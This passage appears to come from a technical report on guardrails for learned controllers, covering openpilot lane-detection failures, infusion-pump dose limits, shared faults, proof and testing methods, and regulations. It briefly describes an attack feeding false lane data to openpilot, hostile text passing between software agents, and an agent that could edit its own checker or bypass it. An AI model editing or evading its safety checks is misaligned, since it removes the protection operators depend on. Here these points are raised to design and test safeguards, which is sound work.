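Later tests found that these failures can happen without an attacker. *LanEvil* (2024) ran openpilot in a simulator on roads with ordinary hazards such as shadows, reflections and damaged surfaces. With road damage, the car drifted more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested seven lane-detection networks on simulated images of such hazards, which cut accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 19.1 points at the highest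 severity. The best training method tested recovered 4.2 points on average.

Road damage lowered the accuracy of those seven networks by only 2.6 points, less than any other hazard did, although it had pushed openpilot far off course in the earlier simulation. The networks and roads differed, but the results suggest that accuracy on single images is a poor predictor of how far a car will drift.

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that on real roads, faded or low-contrast markings often made cars deviate from the lane or made the system disengage. It also found that limited steering torque made lane keeping less effective on sharp curves, a problem that tighter steering limits would worsen.

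### Harm in a quantity nobody measures

A guardrail can limit only what the system measures. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot washing a cup. The robot can complete every movement and still leave the cup dirty, and a guardrail cannot detect this unless the system has a separate way to observe cleanliness.

Hospital infusion pumps can deliver a harmful dose even when the rate is within the set limits. They use conventional software, with no learned model. A nurse enters a drug and a rate, and a "smart" pump compares them with limits the hospital has set in a drug library. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, point out that such a pump cannot detect a change in the patient's condition or an accidental change in the concentration of the solution. If a bag contains twice the stated concentration,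 the patient gets twice the intended dose at a rate the pump accepts.

*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) reports on 2,008 infusions that trained observers checked in 16 English hospital groups. They found errors in 10.3% of infusions with smart pumps and 10.8% without. In 75 cases, staff were giving a medicine or fluid without a valid order, and in 11 they had used the wrong drug, fluid or diluent. Another 77 infusions were running at the wrong rate, but a wrong rate can still be within the limits set for the drug.

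Hospitals chose where to use smart pumps, so the comparison is not a controlled trial. Observers judged only 23 errors potentially harmful, too few to show whether the pumps prevent rare, severe overdoses. However, an earlier hospital study had a similar result. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* reports that Husch and colleagues found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong medicine, and estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented one of these errors.

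### Permitted actions that add up

A limit on each action does not limit the combined effect of many actions, as with MCAS's repeated movements and Knight Capital's millions of small trades. The combined effect of two controllers can also go unlimited, even when both work correctly.

Suppose two dosing stations stand along one pipe. Each has its own learned model and a checker that lets the station add up to 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, so water that passes both can receive 8. The models can also both respond to the same sensor. If it shows too little chlorine at the edge of town and each station adds the whole missing amount, the water gets twice the correction it needs. Neither checker has a record of what the other station did.

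Software agents can fail together without exceeding any total, as when hostile text passed from one protected agent to another in Section 8.

### Limits that are wrong, outdated or widened

A guardrail enforces the number stored in it, even if that number isn't what its designers intended. For example, many drug limits on infusion pumps depend on body weight. If a nurse enters 3.5 kilograms for a baby who weighs 1 kilogram, the pump will allow three and a half times the intended maximum. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, note that newborns' weights also change quickly, so a correct entry can soon be out of date. In the intensive care unit they studied, 40% of the medicines and fluids in the pumps' drug library had no hard maximum.

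A limit can also be too loose from the start. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues looked for such limits before a neonatal unit began using its library of dose limits (*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, 2022). They studied 21 reports of wrong infusion rates to learn which mistakes staff made. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies with doses 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and with the rates of different drugs swapped. Such tests show which errors a limit can stop. For instance, a maximum of three times the usual dose stops a tenfold error but not a twofold one.

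Correct limits go out of date when a hospital buys a new concentration of a drug or changes its treatment rules. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues list delayed updates to the drug library among the common obstacles to using smart pumps. People also widen limits for a good reason and forget to restore them, as Citigroup did with its price limit.

### A fault shared with the model

Sato and colleagues also tested a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot installed. They fed false lane positions from their simulation into the software, rather than marking the road, while the car drove at about 28 miles an hour past cardboard boxes beside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten runs without it.

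Openpilot's lane-departure warning never went off because it used the same lane detection as the steering. The Camry's own systems were separate but did little better. Its collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. The researchers suggest that Toyota had set the braking to respond only when a collision was almost certain, to avoid false alarms. A separate check must also respond early enough to prevent harm.

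Engineers can estimate how much a shared fault matters. Let *q* be how often the model makes a harmful error, *c* the share of those errors whose cause also disables the check, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that the check misses. Then

harmful errors that pass = *q* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*)

Suppose the model makes a harmful error once in 1,000 commands and the check misses 1% of these errors. If the errors and the misses have no shared causes, one command in 100,000 is harmful and passes. If a tenth of the errors have a cause that also disables the check, and the check still misses 1% of the rest, the figure is about one in 9,200. Even if the check caught all the other errors, the figure would be one in 10,000.

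The shared part can also be a data field. If the software that calculates a dose and the software that limits it both read the patient's weight from a field that holds pounds instead of kilograms, the dose and its limit are both 2.2 times too high, so the dose passes.

A faulty clock can defeat several checks at once. The token bucket for chlorine in Section 3 holds 30 tokens and refills at 5 an hour, so a clock that jumps forward by six hours fills an empty bucket immediately. If the clock stops, old sensor readings never appear old. Limits on actions over time are safer with a separate timer that counts elapsed seconds and nobody can reset.

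A guardrail can also have a fault of its own, like the filter that accepted a false reading on Qantas Flight 72.

When a human driver is the safeguard, the driver depends on what the car displays. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. It compared the lane-detection status on the dashboard with a separate camera system and with the driver's steering. The researchers had no certain record of when the markings were hard to detect, so they estimated this from how often the three signals agreed, assuming that the signals' errors were independent.

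By that estimate, the dashboards showed a problem in only 47% of the seconds with degraded lane perception, compared with 80% for the separate system. In some seconds, the dashboard showed the lane as detected while the separate system had low confidence and the driver was not in control of the steering. These seconds were riskier, with the car's position in the lane varying about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed. Results differed widely between manufacturers. Yang and colleagues think this is partly because of how each designs its display, so more complete warnings should be possible.

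### Warnings that people override

Most of the evidence on overridden limits comes from infusion pumps. If a nurse enters a value that breaks a hard limit, they have to change the settings or stop using the drug library. Besides the usual soft limits, some pumps warn the nurse when the rate changes by a large percentage in one step. The nurse can dismiss this warning, so it works as a soft slew-rate limit.

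The largest study, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. All the researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, and the data come from one type of pump between 2014 and 2020.

| Type of alert | Number of alerts | Alerts counted as corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 289,650 | All |
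| Soft limit | 1,256,976 | 80,647 (6%) |
| Large change of rate | 2,574,738 | 55,601 (2%) |

Staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override. Hard limits produced 7% of all alerts but 68% of the corrections. The 68% partly reflects the study's definition, which counted every hard-limit alert as a correction, even though a nurse could respond by running the infusion outside the drug library.

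An override is not necessarily a mistake. Souza and colleagues note that many alerts concern expected changes, such as a deliberate increase in dose. But nurses who dismiss about 45 rate-change warnings for every one they act on may also dismiss an important one.

Melton and colleagues studied about 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati between 2014 and 2016. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum by as much as 29 times. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other 5, nurses had probably set a high rate to fill the tubing quickly. Staff changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after warnings about a soft maximum, but overrode 79% of such warnings.

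Alerts occurred at only about 4% of infusion starts, but they were concentrated on a few patients. One patient accounted for three-quarters of all alerts in one month. Staff overrode 71% of alerts in 2014 and 76% in 2016.

Hard limits reliably stop very large entry errors. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues report that pumps in five adult intensive care units in Bogotá recorded 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks in 35,738 infusions in 2023. One blocked entry for the sedative midazolam was 200 milligrams an hour, when the limit was 15. The highest blocked entry for noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, was 350 times the limit.

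The review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites an intensive care unit where smart pumps prevented 1,136 errors in two years, 74 of them among the most severe. Another review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites a study in which pumps prevented 36,942 departures from safe limits in 124,229 programmings, or about 30%. The share is about 3% in the Baxter study and 0.6% in Cincinnati, counting only doses above a maximum. This range probably reflects how tightly hospitals set their limits and what researchers count more than how often nurses make mistakes. None of these counts measures how many patients would have been harmed.

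Nurses can also avoid the dose limits by running a pump in its basic mode, which applies none. They did so for 13% of infusion starts in Cincinnati and 34% of infusions in Bogotá. In Cincinnati, one reason was that the library lacked many of the fluids in use.

### Remedies and their costs

Independent sensing can help catch faults that affect both the model and its limits, as well as some harmful actions that stay within the limits. A laser scanner or a detailed map could have shown that openpilot's lane lines were false. Sato and colleagues put the price of a scanner at $4,000 or more per car at the time. A map needs constant updating, and an error in the car's estimated position can make a correct lane reading look wrong.

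For infusion pumps, the independent source is the prescription, which can set the rate if the hospital links its electronic records to the pumps. *Beyond Human Error* cites a study in which such links cut administration errors by 15.4% to 54.8%, but warns that staff may bypass the link if it is slower than typing in the rate.

Such checks are easiest to justify where a wrong action would do great harm. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a US government laboratory's report on electricity grids. They say that high-consequence actions, such as automatic grid protection, may need fallback and manual modes, while customers' energy reports can tolerate more automation.

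A cumulative limit stops permitted actions from adding up to a harmful total, but several controllers can share one only if they share a count. The two dosing stations could draw on a common allowance of 4 milligrams per litre, but they would then need a rule for what to do when the connection between them fails. Giving each station a fixed limit of 2 milligrams per litre removes the need for a connection, but neither can then use the other's share when the other is idle.

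Fewer but harder limits reduce the number of warnings that people learn to ignore. In the Baxter data, removing the rate-change warnings would eliminate 62% of alerts and lose at most 13% of corrections. Making every soft limit hard would block the 94% of flagged infusions that staff chose to continue, many of them appropriate. Hard limits should therefore be set well above ordinary use, which means they miss moderate errors. If a hard limit blocks necessary treatment, nurses switch to basic mode, which has no limits.

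Change control requires a recorded reason, a second person's approval and a test of the new value before anyone can alter a limit. This stops people from widening limits unnoticed, but it also slows useful changes. The Cincinnati hospital updated its library four or five times a year, so a missing drug might not be added for about three months, and nurses might infuse it in basic mode until then. An emergency procedure with an automatic expiry date can shorten the wait.

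Regular review of near-limit events can reveal a problem before it causes harm. If the share of a model's commands in the top 5% of the permitted range rises from its usual 2% to 20% in a week, the plant, the model or a sensor has probably changed, even if no command broke a limit. Every month, a team at the Cincinnati hospital reviewed medication problems and whether the hospital's limits were adequate. Such reviews take staff time, and Souza and colleagues cite earlier work showing that hospitals do not consistently analyse their pump data. Reviewing near-limit events also misses harm well inside the limits, such as the wrong drug given at an ordinary rate.

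### Failures, cases and checks

| Kind of failure | Did the guardrail work as designed? | Case | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted command at the wrong moment | Yes | Openpilot follows false lane lines | Comparison with a map or laser scanner, at the risk of false alarms |
| Quantity nobody measures | Yes | A pump delivers a drug that nobody prescribed, at a permitted rate | Comparison with the prescription |
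| Quantity nobody measures | Yes | The refund agent pays a false claim (Section 8) | None that looks only at the call |
| Permitted actions that add up | Yes | MCAS moves the stabiliser repeatedly (Section 3) | A limit on the total movement |
| Several models together | Yes | Hostile text passes from one software agent to another (Section 8) | Separate channels for instructions and data |
| Outdated limit | No | Citigroup leaves its price limit at 15% (Section 9) | An expiry date, which would have reduced the loss but not prevented it |
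| Fault shared with the model | No | Openpilot's lane-departure warning stays silent | A warning based on separate lane detection |
| Fault in the guardrail itself | No | Qantas Flight 72 accepts a false angle (Section 4) | A range check or rate limit on each sensor |
| Overridden warning | No | Citigroup's trader dismisses the soft warnings (Section 9) | A hard limit on the value of the whole basket |
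| Bypassed guardrail | No | Nurses run infusions in basic mode | None in the pump, which applies no dose limits in that mode |

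## How can a guardrail be shown to work?

The dosing pump checker in Section 1 keeps the rate between 0 and 10 litres an hour and lets it change by at most half a litre an hour per command. An engineer can prove that the checker always enforces both limits, but no proof about the checker can show that 10 litres an hour is the right maximum.

### What a proof covers

Let *r* be the rate the learned model requests and *p* the previous rate. The checker works in two steps:

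1. It moves *r* to the nearest value between *p* − 0.5 and *p* + 0.5, and calls the result *v*.
2. It moves *v* to the nearest value between 0 and 10, and sends the result, *u*, to the pump.

Step 2 guarantees that *u* is between 0 and 10. Step 1 guarantees that *v* is within 0.5 of *p*. If *p* is between 0 and 10, step 2 can only move *v* closer to *p*, so *u* is within 0.5 of *p* too. The rate *u* then becomes *p* for the next command, and the same argument applies, so no sequence of requests can break either limit.

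The proof holds only if the starting rate is between 0 and 10. If a technician sets the pump to 12 by hand, the next command cannot be both at most 10 and within 0.5 of 12. Writing out the proof exposes this gap, so the designer can add a rule for it.

The maximum of 10 came from a calculation in Section 2, which assumed 100 grams of chlorine per litre of solution. If the supplier delivers a solution with 120 grams, the same pump rate adds 4.8 milligrams per litre at the lowest flow instead of the permitted 4. Every step of the proof is still correct. Broader claims need more assumptions:

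| Claim | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The checker never outputs more than 10 litres an hour | The installed program is the one the engineers proved, and its processor works |
| The pump never injects more than 10 litres an hour | The pump follows its commands, and every command passes through the checker |
| The pump never adds more than 4 milligrams per litre | The solution has the stated strength, and the flow never drops below 250 cubic metres an hour |
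| The chlorine makes nobody ill | Four milligrams per litre is a safe dose, and no other chlorine enters the water |

Many operators don't know whether their AI systems can send commands to equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, of companies that run industrial equipment. Among AI systems in operational use, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26% could do so. Several suppliers usually provide parts of such a system, and none documents whether the combined system can send commands.

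### The plant, the sensors and the timing

Proofs about a physical result, such as a tank that never overflows, usually depend on a condition like this:

*L* + *e* + *gT* ≤ *M*

*M* is the true limit and *L* is the reading at which the guardrail acts. The sensor can read too low by at most *e*. The level can rise by at most *g* per second, a figure taken from a model of the plant. *T* is the longest time before the guardrail's response takes full effect.

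For the 1,000-litre tank in Section 6, *e* was 10 litres, *g* was 6 litres a second and *T* was 8 seconds, so the guardrail had to act at 942 litres. If a busy network adds 8 seconds of delay, the tank can receive 48 litres more than its capacity. Doubling the inflow has the same effect. If the sensor reads 40 litres too low, the excess can be 30 litres.

Engineers need separate evidence for each number. Calibration records support *e*, and measurements under the heaviest computing load support *T*. Engineers can also use equipment to make an assumption true. For example, a narrow section of pipe limits the inflow whatever the pumps upstream do. A watchdog, a separate timer that closes the valve when the checker misses a deadline, limits the delay.

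### Why a million hours takes three million

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% confidence bound. The same rule works for hours of operation, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure.

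One pump would need 342 years of testing. A thousand identical pumps would need 125 days, but only if they face the full range of conditions and their failures are independent. Testing a thousand pumps in one dry summer provides no evidence about storms. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The artificial-pancreas trial in Section 3 recorded no serious adverse events in fifteen people who each spent 18 hours using the neural network. That is 270 hours, so the bound is 3/270 per hour, and the trial alone can't rule out a serious event every 90 hours, or about every four days. The real uncertainty is larger because successive hours in one patient are not independent.

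The count of fault-free hours also has to restart when the system changes. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks in their cooling system every day, so no version could have more than a day's record. If the checker hasn't changed, its fault-free hours can still count as evidence about it, as long as the new model sends it similar requests.

A system can also run for a long time without an accident and still have a serious flaw. A flaw in conventional software caused the Qantas Flight 72 accident, the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours. If that was the true rate, a 3-million-hour test would have had about a 90% chance of ending without an accident.

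### Injecting faults

Testers can create rare faults instead of waiting for them. At the waterworks, they could freeze the flow reading, multiply it by ten, replace it with "not a number", cut the connection, move the clock forward or restart the checker in the middle of a command. They could also make the model request 1,000 litres an hour or send 100 commands a second. They should write down the correct response to each fault beforehand, because it's easy to justify an odd response afterwards.

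Faults can also combine, as two spikes did on the Qantas flight. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting differences in timing. Testers can simulate most of these and repeat the worst on real equipment.

Another way to test a guardrail is to pair it with a bad model. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that steered itself along taxiways and runways. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, while conventional monitors made their own estimates from satellite positioning, image processing and motion sensors. Software selected the monitor with the highest confidence and commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the estimates time to improve, which avoided some unnecessary stops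 on the runway.

The developers deliberately trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This shows that the monitors could catch a bad model, but not how often they would miss one, because Cofer gives no failure rate.

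Fault injection can greatly reduce the hours of testing needed. Suppose the model makes a dangerous request less than once in 1,000 hours, and the guardrail misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those requests. Dangerous commands then get through less than once in a million hours. To show both limits by the 3/*n* rule, testers need 3,000 hours in which the model makes no dangerous request, and 3,000 injected dangerous requests with no misses. Each limit then holds with 95% confidence, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

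This shortcut fails if the guardrail is more likely to miss real dangerous requests than injected ones. That can happen, for example, when the model and the guardrail rely on the same faulty flow meter (Section 10). Testers should therefore inject faults into shared parts as well as into the model's output.

### Replaying records and running without authority

In a replay, engineers feed old sensor readings and commands through a new guardrail. This works well for input checks, because the guardrail can't change what the sensors recorded, but less well for output limits. If an operator once set the pump to 12 litres an hour and the guardrail would have allowed at most 10, the later chlorine readings in the log still reflect 12. Engineers need a simulator to estimate what would have happened from that point on. They should also test a limit on records they didn't use to set it.

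Engineers can also run the model in shadow mode, where it receives live readings and proposes commands while the existing controller runs the plant. The guardrail checks each proposal and logs its decision. Shadow mode reveals late readings, lost connections and limits that would block ordinary commands, without risk to the plant.

But the model's proposals never affect the next reading. A model that keeps requesting slightly too much chlorine never receives readings of the rise its requests would cause, so its behaviour may change when it takes control. A sensible next step is to give it a narrow range and widen that range gradually, as Google did with its cooling system.

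CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar sequence. Operators should first test the AI system on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production. These include hardware-in-the-loop setups, which usually connect a real controller to a simulated plant. Operators should try the AI system in production only after enough of this testing.

### Counting interventions

After deployment, engineers should count three things: interventions, false interventions (changes to harmless commands) and misses. These are invented results for 100,000 commands:

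| | Harmful command | Harmless command |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail changed it | 48 | 192 |
| Guardrail let it through | 2 | 99,758 |

The guardrail caught 96% of the harmful commands and changed only 0.19% of the harmless ones. But 80% of its interventions were false alarms, so an operator who sees only the interventions could conclude that the guardrail is usually wrong. Publishing only one of these percentages would be misleading.

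A real log doesn't record whether each command was harmful. To decide whether an intervention was false, engineers have to estimate what the refused command would have done, usually in simulation. Harmful commands that pass are harder to find because the guardrail raises no alert. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen commands that passed and find none harmful, as many as 1 in 1,000 could still be harmful, or about 100 of the 99,760 that passed.

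If a guardrail intervenes less often, the model may have improved or the guardrail may have stopped working. The log should therefore include both the original request and the command that replaced it. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that logs should identify the AI system separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which issued a command.

### What official texts require

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance with partners from other governments in December 2025. It recommends safe operating bounds for equipment and limits on how far AI may control equipment without a person involved. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for any limit. It also suggests that operators can move from fixed thresholds to detecting increasingly complex anomalies as they gain experience. That might catch more faults, but the detector would be much harder to test completely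 than a range check.

The US standards agency, NIST, has only begun work on its own guidance. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note from April, gives examples of useful features, including verified guardrails for software agents and deterministic fail-safe controllers for robots and vehicles. It sets no limits and invites operators to help write the full document. NIST's artificial intelligence topic page, *Super intelligence*, still listed it as a concept note at the end of September. NIST is separately revising its general security advice for industrial equipment, and the draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), is open for comment until 30 November.

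ASTM F3269, the aircraft standard mentioned in Section 6, first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. It describes how to surround a "complex function", such as a learned model, with monitors and backups, and leaves the flight limits to the designer. Cofer explains that its developers wanted the US Federal Aviation Administration to accept this design as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could improve the complex function without having the whole aircraft certified again. As an industry standard, it is compulsory only where a regulator or a contract requires it.

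The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates automated insulin dosing through special controls, which are conditions that every device of a given type must meet. It set the conditions for dosing controllers in December 2019, when it authorised the first one. They apply to both conventional and learned controllers and don't specify a maximum dose. A manufacturer has to supply clinical data, show that patients can use the device safely, and trace every hazard to a tested safeguard. Treatment must also stay safe if the controller loses its connection to the sensor or pump.

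The FDA's 2018 rule for the glucose sensors that feed these controllers does set numerical accuracy requirements. For example, tests must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) are within 15 mg/dL of the true value. The sensor may never read below 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180 mg/dL. Designers can use these figures to estimate sensor error when they set a dosing limit, but up to 15% of low readings can still be wrong by more than 15 mg/dL.

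Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and may use backup and fail-safe plans to make it robust. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

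Only two of the texts in this table contain figures that an engineer could program into a check or a test:

| Text | Legal force | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on industrial AI | Voluntary | None |
| NIST concept note | Plan for voluntary guidance | None |
| ASTM F3269 | Industry standard | None for flight limits |
| FDA rule for dosing controllers | Compulsory | None for doses |
| FDA rule for glucose sensors | Compulsory for sensors of this type | Accuracy at different glucose levels |
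| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| UN Regulation 79 (Section 3) | Compulsory where countries apply it | Sideways acceleration and jerk |

The sensor and steering rules each cover one kind of device with one well-understood hazard, so a single set of figures can suit every manufacturer. No single maximum pump rate would suit every waterworks, but a general rule can specify the kinds of limit a system needs. In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends that operators reject AI-generated setpoints outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, flag unusual values and have a person approve changes that affect safety.

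### Is a wrapper enough?

Engineers disagree about whether any model is acceptable inside a verified guardrail. The proof by Mehmood and colleagues in Section 6 holds whatever the inner controller outputs, and much of the research on runtime assurance relies on the same idea. On this view, the guardrail prevents the same harm no matter what kind of controller is inside it.

The International Society of Automation's briefing, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, is stricter about generative AI because its output can vary (Section 1). The briefing sorts control systems into three levels of criticality. At the top two levels, a person must decide on every action that generative AI proposes. The AI may take limited actions alone only at the lowest level.

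Variation in a model's output matters little when a simple limit covers the whole hazard. The proof for the chlorine pump does not depend on where the request comes from, so it would hold even if the request came from a chatbot or a random number generator. The wrapped nuclear equipment in Section 1 also contained software that nobody could verify formally.

The case for excluding generative AI is stronger when nobody can write down which commands are safe. Opening a circuit breaker can prevent a blackout or start one, depending on the state of the whole grid. A range check can't tell which will happen, because the checker would need a detailed model of the grid to do so. Cofer raises the same problem when he asks whether the monitors and the backup can be simpler to verify than the learned model. Even his taxiing aircraft needed three separate ways of estimating its position.

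Engineers can test whether a guardrail is enough by replacing the model, in simulation, with a program that searches for the most harmful commands the guardrail still allows. At the waterworks in Section 5 where the flow stays between 400 and 800 cubic metres an hour, any pump rate from 8 to 16 litres an hour gives a safe dose, so the search would find no harmful one. For that hazard, it doesn't matter what kind of model chooses the rate. The refund agent in Section 8 could lose $2,000 a day, which a shop might accept. On a power grid, a series of individually permitted switching commands could cause a blackout.

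The kind of model matters again if the model can affect the guardrail. A model that outputs only a pump rate cannot change the checker's settings, but a software agent that can run commands might edit them or find another route to the equipment. The proof then depends on preventing the agent from doing either, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.

CISA and ASD's ACSC take a narrower position than the briefing. They state that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because these models can produce plausible but false information. If engineers set a range of 8 to 16 litres an hour for a pump and a language model picks a rate within it, the engineers have made the safety decision. The model makes a safety decision if it sets the range, dismisses an alarm or decides whether to shut down the plant. The agencies' advice is well founded in those cases,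 since no outer limit would correct a wrong decision. Showing that the model makes such an error less than once in a million hours would take 3 million hours of testing, and the testing would have to start again with each new version.

Human approval can fill part of the gap if the person has enough time and separate information. If each check takes 30 seconds and the AI proposes a command every five minutes, approval takes 2.4 hours of work a day. At one command every 30 seconds, approval would occupy someone continuously. In the briefing's car-charging scenario, the operator had time but approved a bad setting because the forecast behind it was wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run the equipment by hand.

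In the briefing's imagined account of how approval might end, grid operators find AI tools useful, come to depend on them, and eventually let them control circuit breakers because the tools are faster and make fewer mistakes. An operator who has approved a thousand good proposals may stop examining them well before anyone formally removes the approval step. A plant can check for this by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong proposal, with the connection to the equipment blocked, and recording whether the operator rejects it.
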